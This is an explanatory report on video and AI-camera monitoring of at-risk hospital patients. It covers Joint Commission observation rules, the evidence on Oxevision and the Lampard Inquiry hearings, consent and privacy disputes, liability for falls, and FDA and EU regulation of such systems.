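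The one exception is that staff may use video in place of direct observation when being in the room would be unsafe for them, for instance because the patient is violent. Even then, one person must watch only that patient, including while the patient sleeps, washes and uses the toilet, and someone must be ready to intervene at once. A technician watching 12 patients would not meet these conditions. The exception therefore protects staff but saves no labour, and saving labour is the main reason hospitals buy video systems.

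Infection is not automatically a reason to use video, because separate Joint Commission guidance allows the observer of a high-risk patient with an infectious disease to stay outside the room. The observer must be able to see the patient fully and continuously and to intervene immediately. A window may be enough if the observer is standing next to the door.

For patients who are not at high risk, the Joint Commission lets the hospital decide whether to use video, and notes that there are no leading practices for monitoring suicide risk this way. The Boston programme's low-impulsivity patients may fall into this category. But hospitals must first identify who is at high risk, and clinicians do that poorly. A hospital that puts its "low-risk" patients on video will include some whose risk it has misjudged.

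The position has softened slightly. HFM Magazine's *Joint Commission addresses video monitoring* quotes an earlier version, which said that video "would not be acceptable" for high-risk patients. The later version adds "generally" and limits the requirement to patients with access to something dangerous. That limit makes little difference on an ordinary ward, where the bed is surrounded by equipment and fittings that a psychiatric unit would remove.

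The rule appears to stand under the National Performance Goals that took effect in January 2026, but the new goals don't state it explicitly. Joint Commission's *Reducing the Risk for Suicide* summarizes the relevant goal, which requires hospitals to assess patients who screen positive, record their level of risk, and follow written policies on training, reassessment and monitoring. The summary neither explicitly permits nor forbids video. The video guidance interprets the older safety goals, which are now part of the new ones. The Joint Commission last reviewed that guidance in February 2022, so a hospital planning to rely on the exception would be wise to ask whether it still applies.

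### Whether being watched helps

The evidence for one-to-one observation is limited, although the rule treats it as the safe option. A 2020 review of continuous observation on mental health wards, which HSSIB cites, found little evidence that it works and warned that it can be restrictive and distressing. When researchers asked patients and carers which mental health practices had little value or did harm, continuous observation was one of the most common answers.

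Slemon, Jenkins and Bungay (2017) argue more broadly, in *Safety in psychiatric inpatient care*, that psychiatric units treat safety as the highest value and so keep using practices, such as close observation and locked doors, that do not work and that patients experience as harmful. They say these practices turn nurses into guards, which damages the relationship through which nurses could help. They also write that evidence refutes the effectiveness of these practices. For constant observation this seems too strong, because a lack of good studies is not evidence that it fails. But that lack does mean hospitals are imposing a serious intrusion on patients without knowing that it protects them.

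*Suicidal patients’ experiences regarding their safety during psychiatric in-patient care*, a review of interview studies, reports that patients felt constant observation protected them from their own impulses, and some considered it life-saving. Others kept looking for ways to harm themselves while staff watched. Support from the observer mattered most to patients. Those who did not get it felt like objects, and their anxiety and symptoms got worse.

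Many mental health staff told HSSIB that support and engagement keep patients safe, and that guarding them does not. One former patient recalled being under observation during a World Cup, after months without seeing their sons. An observer talked about the football, and the patient felt closer to the sons, who would be watching the same matches. The observer did not know he was having this effect. Emily-May's notes, by contrast, record her frustration that many different people were looking after her and nobody took the time to talk. A nurse then sat with her for about an hour.

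If engagement is what helps, replacing a sitter with a camera would remove the part of observation that patients value and leave only the watching, which they resent. This is a strong objection to video, but the evidence for it comes mostly from patient and staff accounts rather than counts of self-harm or deaths. Treatment studies offer some indirect support. *Umbrella review of psychosocial and ward-based interventions* found that cognitive behavioural therapy reduces repeated self-harm and that dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions, makes it less frequent. But a course of therapy with a trained professional is very different from a chat with a sitter, and the reviews it covered varied in quality.

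Many sitters do not talk to their patients, though the objection also assumes that they do. Some lack training, some are afraid of saying the wrong thing, and some think of the job as guarding. A patient might prefer a camera to a silent stranger at arm's length, particularly in the bathroom. A technician could also talk through the speaker, but one watching six or more patients could not spend an hour with any of them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a remote conversation has any of the benefits of one in person.

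A trial comparing observation with something less intrusive would be difficult, because wards almost always place patients at risk of self-harm under constant observation. Staff fear being blamed if a patient comes to harm, and hospitals also have legal reasons for caution. In 2024 HSSIB recommended that the UK's Department of Health and Social Care assess whether research into continuous observation was feasible. It left technology out of its investigation because general hospitals in England were not using any for this purpose. Mental health wards were already using some, and one of their systems, the bedroom camera Oxevision, has since come before the Lampard Inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex.

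## Camera monitoring on English mental health wards

Oxevision is an infrared camera system that monitors psychiatric patients in their bedrooms. Its maker, Oxehealth, started in 2012 as a University of Oxford spin-out and tried its technology in baby monitors before settling on mental health wards in 2015, according to REF 2021's *Impact case study (REF3)*. The company and the product are now both called LIO. About half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run the wards, have used the system, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*.

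### What Oxevision measures

Oxevision tracks movement continuously, but it measures pulse and breathing only when a member of staff takes a reading.

The software tracks movement by dividing the room into the bed, the floor and the doorways to the bathroom and corridor. It can alert staff when, for example, a patient gets out of bed. Alerts go to an office screen and to tablets that staff carry. Staff can then open a blurred view of the room for a limited time. EPUT, the main mental health trust in Essex, lists reducing self-harm among its reasons for installing the system.

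To take a reading, staff open a clear view. According to Oxehealth's *How does Oxevision work?*, this view closes after 15 seconds. Cameras of this kind estimate pulse from tiny changes in the light that skin reflects, and breathing from chest movement.

Between readings, the system does not check whether the patient is well. *Oxevision opt out consent patient information leaflet*, which the CNTW trust in northern England gives its patients, says that staff get no alert if a patient's heart rate or breathing changes. The system doesn't detect sound, and staff cannot watch the camera constantly. The system may therefore alert staff when a patient gets out of bed but fail to alert them when a patient in bed stops breathing.

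According to *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology*, staff in secure hospitals do most checks through a window in the bedroom door every 15 to 30 minutes and can miss incidents or a decline in health. Going into the room at night to take a pulse can wake the patient. Cameras appeal to hospitals because they can measure what a glance through the window may miss, such as the patient's breathing, without anyone opening the door. TEWV, another trust, describes the system in its staff instructions, *Oxehealth Procedure* (2024), as an "assistive tool" that works alongside other care.

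### The studies of Oxevision

No randomised trial has tested Oxevision on mental health wards. Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at Oxford, reviewed 45 papers about the system for the Lampard Inquiry (2026). They found "only limited and cautious support" for using it. The system seems technically feasible, but they found no strong independent evidence that it makes patients safer.

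*The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review, found seven studies of Oxevision's effects. The reviewers rated all seven as low quality, and each study had a declared conflict of interest. Three were economic analyses based on cost calculators.

The studies Donnelly and Christodoulou discussed include two led by Ndebele, one by Wright and Singh, and a meta-analysis led by Kekic that pools results from several trusts.

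| Study | Patients or wards | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndebele, 2022 | 31 patients on a male psychiatric intensive care ward | 12 months before and 12 after | Fewer assaults and less rapid sedation after assaults |
| Wright and Singh, 2022 | Two dementia wards | 12 months before and 22 after | Fewer falls at night and fewer emergency department visits |
| Ndebele, 2024 | One male and one female ward | Before and after, with control wards | Bedroom self-harm down 44% relative to the control wards |
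| Kekic, 2026 | Six trusts | Pooled incident reports | Critics dispute what it shows |

The first three studies come from one trust, Coventry and Warwickshire, so they provide little evidence of how the system would work elsewhere. Oxehealth employees were involved in both of Ndebele's studies, and the company also helped compile and analyse the data for the first. Donnelly told the inquiry that such arrangements are common in medical research and can produce good studies if there are safeguards, such as publishing the analysis plan in advance.

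Wright and Singh's results for falls are promising. Oxehealth's *Oxevision Evidence* reports seven of the more serious falls before the system went live and one after. It says there were too few to calculate a p-value, but a rough calculation is possible. If the counts cover the full 12 months before and 22 months after, at least seven of the eight falls would occur in the shorter period by chance only about 0.4% of the time. This assumes the falls were independent, but one frail patient could account for several. The wards could also have changed in other ways.

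One-to-one observation on the dementia wards dropped by 71%, but the hospital changed its policy during the study, so Wright and Singh did not analyse the drop further. Oxehealth's page says the two units saved 7,810 clinical hours a year, slightly less than the time needed to keep one sitter with one patient around the clock for a year.

Ndebele's 44% needs more explanation. On the wards with cameras, bedroom self-harm decreased by only 22%, which was not statistically significant. The rest of the reported effect comes from an increase on the control wards, which follows from the other two figures:

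(1 − 0.22) ÷ (1 − 0.44) = 0.78 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1.39

Self-harm on the control wards therefore increased by about 39%, and nobody knows why. Chua and colleagues argue in a critique that comparing a decrease on one ward with an increase on another exaggerates the benefit. Donnelly and Christodoulou considered this fair, but it goes too far as a general rule, because control wards are meant to show what would have happened without the cameras. Donnelly pointed out that the 22% decrease would look much more impressive if dozens of control wards had got worse. But this study had only two, and a few very unwell patients could easily have caused the 39% increase.

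The cameras did better on ligature incidents in bedrooms, which decreased significantly on the camera wards even without the comparison, according to the systematic review. However, a count of bedroom incidents cannot show whether some patients harmed themselves elsewhere instead.

### The disputed meta-analysis

Kekic's team first published a meta-analysis covering fewer trusts. According to Oxehealth's *Vision-based patient monitoring in behavioral health settings*, it showed a 39% decrease in self-harm relative to control wards. The journal later retracted the paper because its conflict-of-interest section did not disclose that some of the authors worked for Oxehealth. It did not cite an error in the data. Those authors had listed their employer in their affiliations, but the journal removed the affiliations before peer review, so the reviewers could not have known. Kekic disagreed with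 the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

The 2026 version extends the analysis to six trusts and covers self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquillisation. According to a critique, four of these five measures had no statistically significant association with the system. The critique is listed on the website that carries *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), an account of the hearings by the campaign group Stop Oxevision.

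A non-significant result does not prove that the system has no effect. The critics' point is still important, because testing five outcomes makes a good result by chance more likely than testing one. If Oxevision affected none of the five and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

Pooling results from six trusts solves the problem of small studies only if the studies are similar enough to combine. Christodoulou warned that each study has its own quirks, and that a meta-analysis can end up comparing things that are not comparable.

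### How staff relied on the camera in the Markham case

Nicholas Markham died in April 2024 while in the care of a mental health service. The law firm Ison Harrison has published an account of his inquest, which ended in May 2026. His family had repeatedly warned staff about his physical health, including hypothermia, over-sedation and confusion. The inquest heard that Oxevision is an adjunct to care, meant to supplement physical checks. On his last night, staff used it in place of them:

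1. Staff observed him through Oxevision instead of face to face, and nobody physically checked him for many hours.
2. They rarely recorded his vital signs. When they could not get a reading, they were supposed to go and see him, but they did not do so consistently.
3. They repeatedly recorded "movement" without explaining it.
4. They recorded him as "asleep" at the final observation, when he had already died.

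The coroner found that some staff misunderstood what the system was for and took too much reassurance from it. Training also had gaps, and it was unclear who was responsible for what.

Oxevision's one clear advantage over looking through the window is that it can measure breathing. Staff lose that advantage when they write "asleep" without getting a reading, because they are judging from a picture of someone lying still. A nurse at the door might make the same mistake, but a nurse who knows they have only looked may be less confident than one who believes a medical device is monitoring the patient.

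Failed readings are easy to dismiss because most of them are probably harmless. Suppose staff take hourly readings from 18 patients over a ten-hour night, and one reading in ten fails because the patient is moving or covered by a blanket. Staff would then have to make 18 visits a night, and would nearly always find the patient well. After a few weeks, they could easily start treating a missing reading as a camera fault. The camera would still save 162 of the 180 visits, provided staff made the other 18.

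The coroner concluded that Markham died of natural causes. He had inhaled material into his lungs and was short of oxygen, and he had an undiagnosed heart-muscle disease that can cause sudden death. Earlier intervention would not have saved him. The inquest is therefore good evidence that staff relied too much on Oxevision, but not that this caused his death. The same reliance might be fatal for a patient whom prompt treatment could save.

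### Deaths in Essex

The Lampard Inquiry is examining more than 2,000 deaths of people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023, only some of which involve Oxevision. Elise Sebastian, 16, died in 2021. A lawyer for her family says staff muted Oxevision's alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes, according to Hits Radio. Sophie Alderman, 27, took her own life in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother says nobody answered the alert, and that the camera worsened her daughter's fear of being spied on.

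In Markham's case, staff trusted observations that gave them too little information, whereas in both Essex cases, by the families' accounts, the system alerted staff and nobody came in time. The inquiry also heard general testimony that staff muted alerts or turned the volume down, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. One would expect staff with alarm fatigue to mute alerts, but nobody seems to have published the share of Oxevision alerts that need no action.

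EconoTimes, citing the Guardian, reports that five EPUT patients monitored by Oxevision died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. Like the counts of deaths under ordinary observation, this number means little without the total number of patients monitored. Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at the system's maker, told the inquiry of 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to patients who could otherwise have come to serious harm. This figure, the maker's main one, also means little without that total. Some of those patients would have been fine anyway, and staff would have reached others without the alert.

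### The July and October 2026 hearings

In July 2026 the inquiry held three weeks of hearings on subjects including observation and technology. It heard from EPUT staff, bereaved families, a consultant mental health nurse and the two statisticians. The Lampard Inquiry's *Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence Paper* (2026) summarises written evidence from four other trusts. One of these, North East London, decided to use Oxevision on its inpatient wards after a pilot that began in a single seclusion suite on a male intensive care unit. Staff already closely watch a patient isolated in a seclusion suite, so a pilot there would be little evidence of whether staff on an ordinary ward will answer alerts from many bedrooms.

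Before an earlier hearing, EPUT left lawyers less than three working days to read its statement describing "very substantial changes" to its use of the system. The chair, Baroness Lampard, said she was "extremely dissatisfied", according to the BBC's *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust*. EPUT apologised.

The inquiry then devoted its October hearing to interim recommendations it might make before its final report. The Lampard Inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026) lists two subjects, resuscitation and the use of technology in observation, and says the evidence would cover the whole country where appropriate. England's health department and NHS England, which oversees the health service, received permission to prepare for the hearing together.

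At the closing session on 20 October, Peter Mant, a barrister for more than 70 bereaved families, asked the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision. He argued that staff had used remote monitoring in place of visits and so had fewer chances to give direct care. Brenda Campbell, who represents other families, asked for its use in bedrooms and wards to end. In December 2025 she had asked for EPUT to safely stop using it in bedrooms within three months. A gradual halt makes sense because a ward that depends on the cameras would need enough staff to resume physical checks before switching them off.

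The maker disputes that the system is unsafe. Cozens told the inquiry in October 2025 that the system had been critical in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward, and had freed staff from paperwork. She accepted that it "may not be suitable for everyone". A spokesperson told Novara Media that patient safety was the company's "absolute priority" (*‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, 2026).

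Baroness Lampard has said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). By early December 2026 she had apparently made none. Her test does not require proof that Oxevision has caused a death. She could reasonably decide that it is an urgent risk for staff to replace physical checks with a camera, even though the studies do not show whether the system helps or harms patients overall. She might then recommend making physical checks mandatory instead of suspending the system.

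### Consent and privacy

Much of the opposition to Oxevision would remain even if it worked perfectly. When the inquiry's lawyer asked Cozens whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered, "Possibly, yes". NSUN, a network of people with experience of mental distress, says the company had never acknowledged this before.

Oxehealth and its critics disagree about what its camera records. The company says that it records no clear video, and that authorised staff investigating a serious incident can see only blurred footage. Williamson (2026), in *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, reports that the system films patients around the clock and that staff can open unblurred live video at any time. Part of this disagreement may be about wording. The camera has to run continuously to detect movement, and a 15-second limit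 on each clear view doesn't necessarily limit how often staff open one. Pennine Care's *Oxevision FAQs* says its staff may use the video only while taking a pulse or breathing rate, but patients have to trust staff to follow that rule. The two accounts also conflict on a question of fact, which is whether the system stores clear video. Lawyers for Stop Oxevision have asked the UK's data protection regulator to investigate how the system collects, processes and keeps patients' data.

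Some patients find the camera distressing. In *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”*, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) reply to critics of their interview study at a high-secure hospital and confirm that patients there reported paranoia and anxiety. A bedroom camera could worsen the illness of a patient who already believes that someone is spying on them. Studies that count only falls, assaults and self-harm would miss this harm unless it led to one of those incidents.

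Trusts also differ in how they obtain consent. According to Oxehealth, guidance from a national forum of mental health nursing directors sets out two ways to do so. With opt-out consent, the term used in the title of CNTW's leaflet, the system is on unless the patient objects, while with opt-in consent it stays off until the patient agrees. The difference matters most for patients who are too unwell or frightened to say anything, since only opt-out consent puts them on camera. NHS England has separate guidance, *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, which is in the Lampard Inquiry's evidence.

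EPUT now requires staff to get a patient's informed consent before activating Oxevision. In March 2026 an ombudsman ordered the trust to compensate a patient, "Miss B", for failings in how it had used the system in her care. The trust held a rapid review, which considered either pausing the system or continuing with immediate controls, and then adopted the consent requirement. According to Stop Oxevision, a 2025 review of the trust's consent arrangements had given only "limited assurance". Alderman's mother says there was no clear record that her daughter had understood or agreed to the camera.

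Opt-in consent also makes the existing studies less useful as a guide. Patients who refuse may include those most afraid of cameras and those who intend to harm themselves. If so, the monitored patients would be at lower risk. The system would have fewer incidents to prevent, and a ward could record fewer incidents among these patients simply because the others had declined.

### Device, training or staffing

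The failures could come from the device, from poor training or from having too few staff, and each would call for a different remedy.

There is little sign that the device broke down. Ison Harrison says that Oxevision did not malfunction in Markham's case, and the families in the two Essex cases complain that staff muted or did not answer its alerts. But the design may still be dangerous, because Oxevision raises no alarm when a patient stops breathing, and staff must decide what a missing reading means. The known cases may also understate technical faults, since an incident that the software missed leaves less of a record than a muted alert. The results given to the inquiry for the four studies above do not include a miss rate.

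Markham's case provides the strongest evidence about training, because the coroner found gaps in training and staff who misunderstood the system. Better training could correct the belief that Oxevision warns staff when a patient deteriorates. It would help less when a nurse knows what a missing reading means but is dealing with an emergency in another room.

Evidence of short staffing comes mainly from Essex. According to the law firm Bindmans, the inquest into Alderman's death heard that staff shortages were common on her ward. This does not show that the ward was short of staff when she died, or that an extra nurse would have answered the alert. Pennine Care says it uses Oxevision in addition to its existing staff, but a ward can keep the same number of staff and have them make fewer visits. Ison Harrison's account of the Markham inquest mentions training, unclear responsibility and over-reliance,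 but not a lack of staff.

The three causes probably reinforce one another. A ward that is short of staff has more reason to replace visits with a camera and less time to train anyone to use it, and temporary staff may not know the rules. A design that lets staff record "asleep" without a reading makes it easier to replace visits.

Hospitals may already have some of the data needed to tell these causes apart. EPUT's evidence to the inquiry includes a monthly usage report from Oxehealth, and a trust could compare such records with its staff rotas. If staff failed to visit after a failed reading mostly on understaffed shifts, more staff would probably help. If this happened mostly when new or temporary staff were on duty, training would be the better remedy. If trained staff on fully staffed wards still ignored failed readings, the trust should change the device or stop using it for night checks.

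## Who is liable when a monitored patient is harmed

Suppose a confused man with poor balance gets out of bed at 3 am, falls and breaks his hip. The hospital had put an AI camera in his room, and a technician from an outside company was screening its alerts. Whether anyone owes him compensation depends largely on what went wrong. The software may have failed to raise an alert, the technician may have dismissed an alert, or the nurse may have received one while helping someone else.

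### Who could be responsible

In the United States, the man would usually sue for negligence. He would have to prove that someone owed him a duty of care and did not meet it, and that this caused his injury.

| Party | Possible grounds for liability | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Bedside nurse | Ignored an alert, or left him alone without good reason | Was with a patient in more urgent need |
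| Monitor technician | Dismissed a real alert, or gave up when the nurse did not answer | Followed the agreed escalation rules |
| Hospital | Its employees were negligent, or it had too few staff or trained them badly | Gave the care that a reasonably careful hospital would give |
| Outside monitoring company | Its technician was negligent, or had too many patients to watch | The hospital set the rules, or its nurse came late |
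| Software maker | The software was defective, or the warnings about its limits were inadequate | Told staff to keep checking the patient |

An employer normally has to pay for harm its staff negligently cause at work, a rule called vicarious liability. In a California case on the legal database Leagle, a patient fell after a nurse put him on a walker and left him unattended. He sued the nurse and, vicariously, the hospital.

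A hospital can also be negligent when its nurse did nothing wrong. *ICU Patient Falls Out Of Bed*, an item from a nursing-law newsletter, describes a 92-year-old woman who fell in a Louisiana cardiac intensive care unit while her nurse was responding to an emergency in another room. In 1996 an appeal court cleared the nurse but found the hospital negligent for having too few staff. A nurse who receives two bed-exit alerts at once is in a similar position.

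When an outside company does the monitoring, responsibility also depends on who wrote the escalation rules. Hicuity Health sells a remote sitter service and lets each hospital customise the escalation steps. If a hospital tells the company's technicians to speak to a patient three times before calling a nurse, and the patient falls after the second attempt, the technician may have done what the hospital asked.

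*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) reports that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

### Proving that an alert would have helped

A patient who should have had an alarm may still lose in court if she cannot show that it would have brought help in time. This was one reason Mintha Bishop lost *Bishop v. Ohio State Univ. Wexner Med. Ctr.* (2020). Her nurses had classed her as a high fall risk, but no bed alarm was on when she got up at about 5 am, and both nurses were on another floor getting coffee. She took a few steps and fell, breaking her jaw and cheekbone.

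One nurse testified that Bishop had declined the alarm, though the nurse had not written this down. The magistrate believed her and accepted that Bishop had the right to refuse. He also found that Bishop had not proved an alarm would have prevented the fall. Her medical expert said staff usually respond within 30 seconds, before most elderly patients have got out of bed. But neither of her experts knew the ward's layout or where the staff were, and Bishop herself said she fell after only two steps. She also admitted she had been fully awake and wanted to show people she could walk. The man with the broken hip might therefore do better on some of these points.

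The same problem could defeat a claim over software that missed a bed exit. A patient generally has to prove that an alert would more likely than not have prevented his fall. If the only evidence was the ward's average, he would lose his claim against the software maker, because only about 31% of alerts in the earlier illustration brought help in time. The hospital could then argue that its slow response made no difference because there was no alert to respond to, so he could lose both claims even though the software and the hospital both performed badly.

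Courts prefer evidence about the night the patient was harmed, such as where the nurse was and how quickly she answered the previous alert. Some states compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome, which could help a patient who was harmed while being monitored.

Patients may also need an expert just to get to trial. States usually set extra requirements for malpractice claims, such as an expert's statement that the claim has merit, according to ECRI's *When Is a Fall from a Bed or Table Ordinary versus Medical Negligence?* (2020). Claims of ordinary negligence avoid these requirements, but it is hard to predict which falls will count as ordinary negligence. A Florida court treated a fall as a malpractice matter even though it happened when the nurse helping the patient out of bed answered her phone.

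New York Appellate Digest (2021) summarises a case about a man who fell on his way back from the bathroom in a rehabilitation facility. An appeal court held that failing to provide a bed alarm was a question of malpractice, and the claim failed because the plaintiff had submitted no expert evidence. A claim that a hospital should have used an AI camera would probably also be treated as malpractice and need expert evidence.

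### How courts and insurers have settled earlier cases

No court seems to have decided a case about AI monitoring of a hospital patient. The closest recent lawsuit concerns remote doctors. According to *Patient Dies in Telehealth ICU With No Doctors Present*, the family of 26-year-old Conor Hylton sued a Connecticut hospital in March 2026. They allege that no intensive care specialists were present in the unit where he died. Fierce Healthcare's *Yale New Haven Health hospital's tele-ICU model highlighted in wrongful death lawsuit* also reports an allegation that the attending physician on site did not know how to find the unit. No court has tested these claims yet.

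*Nurse Case Study* (2025), published by the nurses' insurance programme NSO and its insurer, CNA, describes the most relevant settled case. A 60-year-old woman was recovering from a cardiac arrest in an intensive care unit with continuous video monitoring. A physiotherapist had recorded that she was confused and had poor balance when standing. Her nurse left her in a recliner to wash herself, with her daughter in the room, and did not tell either of them that she should stay seated. The video shows her standing for 26 seconds before she fell on her face. She was permanently paralysed from the neck down.

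The patient's family sued the hospital, the nurse and several doctors. The nurse's insurer thought the case would be hard to defend, particularly because of the video and the detailed notes on the patient's fall risk. An expert could have testified that a delay in diagnosis made the injury worse, but this would have meant blaming other defendants, and the nurse still worked on the unit. The insurer settled, paying more than $1 million on the nurse's behalf. The case study does not give the other defendants' payments, so it does not show how the defendants divided responsibility overall.

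It also does not mention anyone responding to the live video. An alert as the woman began to stand would have given staff about 26 seconds to reach her before she fell. The Malaysian unit's median response time was 21 seconds, so a nurse responding at that speed would have arrived just before the fall, but about half of the responses there took longer.

Juries have sometimes held the hospital liable but not the individual nurse. *81-year-old woman's fall from bed after surgery* (Capozzola and Terrence, 2013) describes a suit alleging that a hospital should have used alarms or a sitter. The jury cleared the nurse but awarded $3.5 million against the hospital, and a state limit on damages reduced the award to $1.8 million. A hospital can also be found liable when it did use an alarm. *Hospital Hit With $909K Verdict for Patient's Bone-Breaking Fall* (Crisco) reports a case in which the defence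 pointed to the patient's bed alarm, but her lawyer called the precautions "form over substance" and said the hospital should have raised a third bed rail.

Two cases on MDedge, a medical news site, involve the observation of suicidal patients. In Hawaii, a family said a nurse had misread an order for checks every 15 minutes and stopped them too soon. The hospital settled for a confidential sum, and a jury cleared the psychiatrist, who said he had not known that the checks had stopped. In New York, a psychiatrist halved the frequency of a patient's checks the day after admission, and the patient died the next day. The jury awarded $71,989 and put 65% of the fault on the hospital and 35% on the psychiatrist. The hospital's share would be about $46,800, although some states let a plaintiff collect the whole award from one defendant.

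A New Jersey jury used the same split, assigning 65% of the fault to a supervising nurse and 35% to a technician, according to Expert Institute's *Nurse guiding man with Alzheimer's*. The technician had tried to physically restrain a patient, so the case is weak evidence of how a jury would treat someone watching a screen. None of these awards shows what a typical claim is worth, because publications tend to report large verdicts and many settlements are secret.

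### What it means to call a system an adjunct

The man could also sue the software maker under product liability law, arguing that the software had a design defect or that the maker had not properly warned users about its limits. American courts have not settled whether software sold on its own counts as a product, but a camera sold with its software is easier to treat as one.

A missed exit does not prove that the software is defective. On the earlier 20-patient ward, software with a sensitivity of 98% would miss about 730 exits a year while working as advertised. The man would have a stronger case if the maker's records showed a sensitivity of only 90%, or if the software often missed patients under blankets and the manual didn't mention this.

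Makers can limit their responsibility by calling a system an adjunct to staff checks, as Oxevision was described at the Markham inquest. This description leaves the duty to watch the patient with staff. If a nurse skips a check because the camera is on, the maker can point to its instructions.

That defence is weaker if the maker's advertising encourages the behaviour its instructions forbid. Hicuity Health advertised its remote sitters as a "safe, cost-effective alternative to in-person sitters" and promised to cut sitter costs by 30%. A hospital can hardly save that much without removing sitters. If a maker advertised AI cameras this way, a patient could argue that the maker expected hospitals to rely on them and should have designed them for that use.

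Contracts can change who ends up paying. Suppose a jury awards the man $1 million and attributes 70% of the fault to the hospital and 30% to the maker. The maker would normally pay $300,000. But if the hospital had signed an indemnity, a promise to cover the maker's losses, it would have to reimburse that sum and would pay the full $1 million. A disclaimer in the same contract would usually not bind the man, because he never signed it. Courts may also refuse to enforce such terms, particularly after gross negligence.

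### How the FDA classifies these systems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices according to their intended use and risk. It puts fall alarms in Class I, the lowest-risk class. According to the FDA's *Product Classification*, fall alarm makers must register with the agency but generally do not need its clearance before selling the alarms.

This category was written for much simpler devices. The regulation, reproduced in Innolitics' *21 CFR 880.2400*, describes a battery-powered device under a mattress. The FDA's product code PJO, for one kind of fall alarm, covers sensor pads and alarms that clip to clothing. Yet AccessGUDID's *Teton Fall Detection* (2025), an entry in the US device database, lists an AI camera under that code and gives no premarket submission number. Makers supply the database's information, so the entry does not show that the FDA examined the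 camera or agreed with the code.

A device may lose its exemption if it uses a fundamentally different technology from others of its type, and AI video arguably does. But Innolitics lists another Class I code, for a "Bed-Patient Activity Monitoring System", and marks it as software, so the FDA seems willing to treat at least some monitoring software as low-risk.

Calling the software an aid to nurses' judgement would probably not take it outside device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, lists four conditions that decision-support software must meet to avoid being a device. Two of them are particularly hard for bed-exit software:

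- **It must not analyse medical images.** The FDA counts any image as medical if someone analyses it for a medical purpose, even if the camera did not record it for one.
- **Clinicians must be able to review the basis for its advice.** The FDA considers this unlikely when a decision is urgent, and warns that people rely on automated suggestions more when they have little time.

A fall-risk score calculated from a patient's record might meet the conditions if it helped a nurse plan care over several days. In the guidance's example of software that predicts heart problems, a general prediction of future risk may go unregulated, but a prediction for the next 24 hours remains a device function. The guidance is not legally binding, and software that counts as a device can still be in Class I.

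Hospitals should be careful with phrases such as "FDA registered", because registration does not mean that the FDA has checked how many falls a camera misses. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kami Vision announces Fall Detect Camera for home safety* uses a similar phrase for a home camera. Clearance may cover only one of a device's functions. According to AASM's *FDA clears Oxevision sleep monitoring*, Oxehealth announced in May 2024 that its camera software had received clearance, but the function described was sleep monitoring. Makers of the highest-risk devices can sometimes use FDA approval to block lawsuits under state law, but the maker of an exempt fall alarm has no such approval.

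### European law

In the European Union, the intended purpose also determines whether software is a medical device. The purposes listed in the Medical Device Regulation include preventing disease and monitoring an injury, but not preventing injuries. A maker could therefore argue that a bed-exit alarm is not a medical device. If software is a medical device, its risk class depends on what it does. Software that monitors vital signs such as breathing, where a change could mean immediate danger, needs an independent assessment before sale. Software that only detects an empty bed might be in the lowest class, in which makers certify most products themselves.

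This difference also matters under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk only if the device needs an independent assessment, so the rules for high-risk systems might not apply to a simple bed-exit camera. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it record events automatically. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

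Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would begin for medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, a hospital that installs a camera in December 2026 will use it for months before the duties apply.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, will help patients injured by products that makers put on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the maker can try to rebut this.

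Makers cannot use a contract to exclude their liability to the patient. If a defect and a nurse's mistake both contributed to the harm, the mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the patient, though the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. Not every missed bed exit is a defect under the directive. A court would consider how safe people are entitled to expect the product to be, taking into account how the maker presented it. Advertising a camera as a replacement for sitters could therefore increase the maker's liability.

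National law still governs negligence by hospitals and nurses. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI and negligence in 2025. Courts in England, which is outside the EU, also expect hospitals to watch some patients directly. University Hospital Southampton's *Falling from hospital property* describes a confused man who walked through unlocked doors to a hospital roof and fell. The court found that the hospital should have given him direct nursing supervision and restricted his movements by locking doors.

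### Medicare's payment rule

A hospital can lose money after a fall even if nobody sues. Medicare pays American hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, depending on the patient's diagnoses. A broken hip during the stay could once move the patient into a category that paid the hospital more. Since October 2008, Medicare has ignored certain injuries that were not present on admission when calculating the payment, according to CMS's *Hospital-Acquired Conditions*. The law describes these as conditions that hospitals "could reasonably have" prevented by following evidence-based guidelines. That description does not establish negligence in a particular case, and Medicare withholds the extra payment whether or not anyone was at fault.

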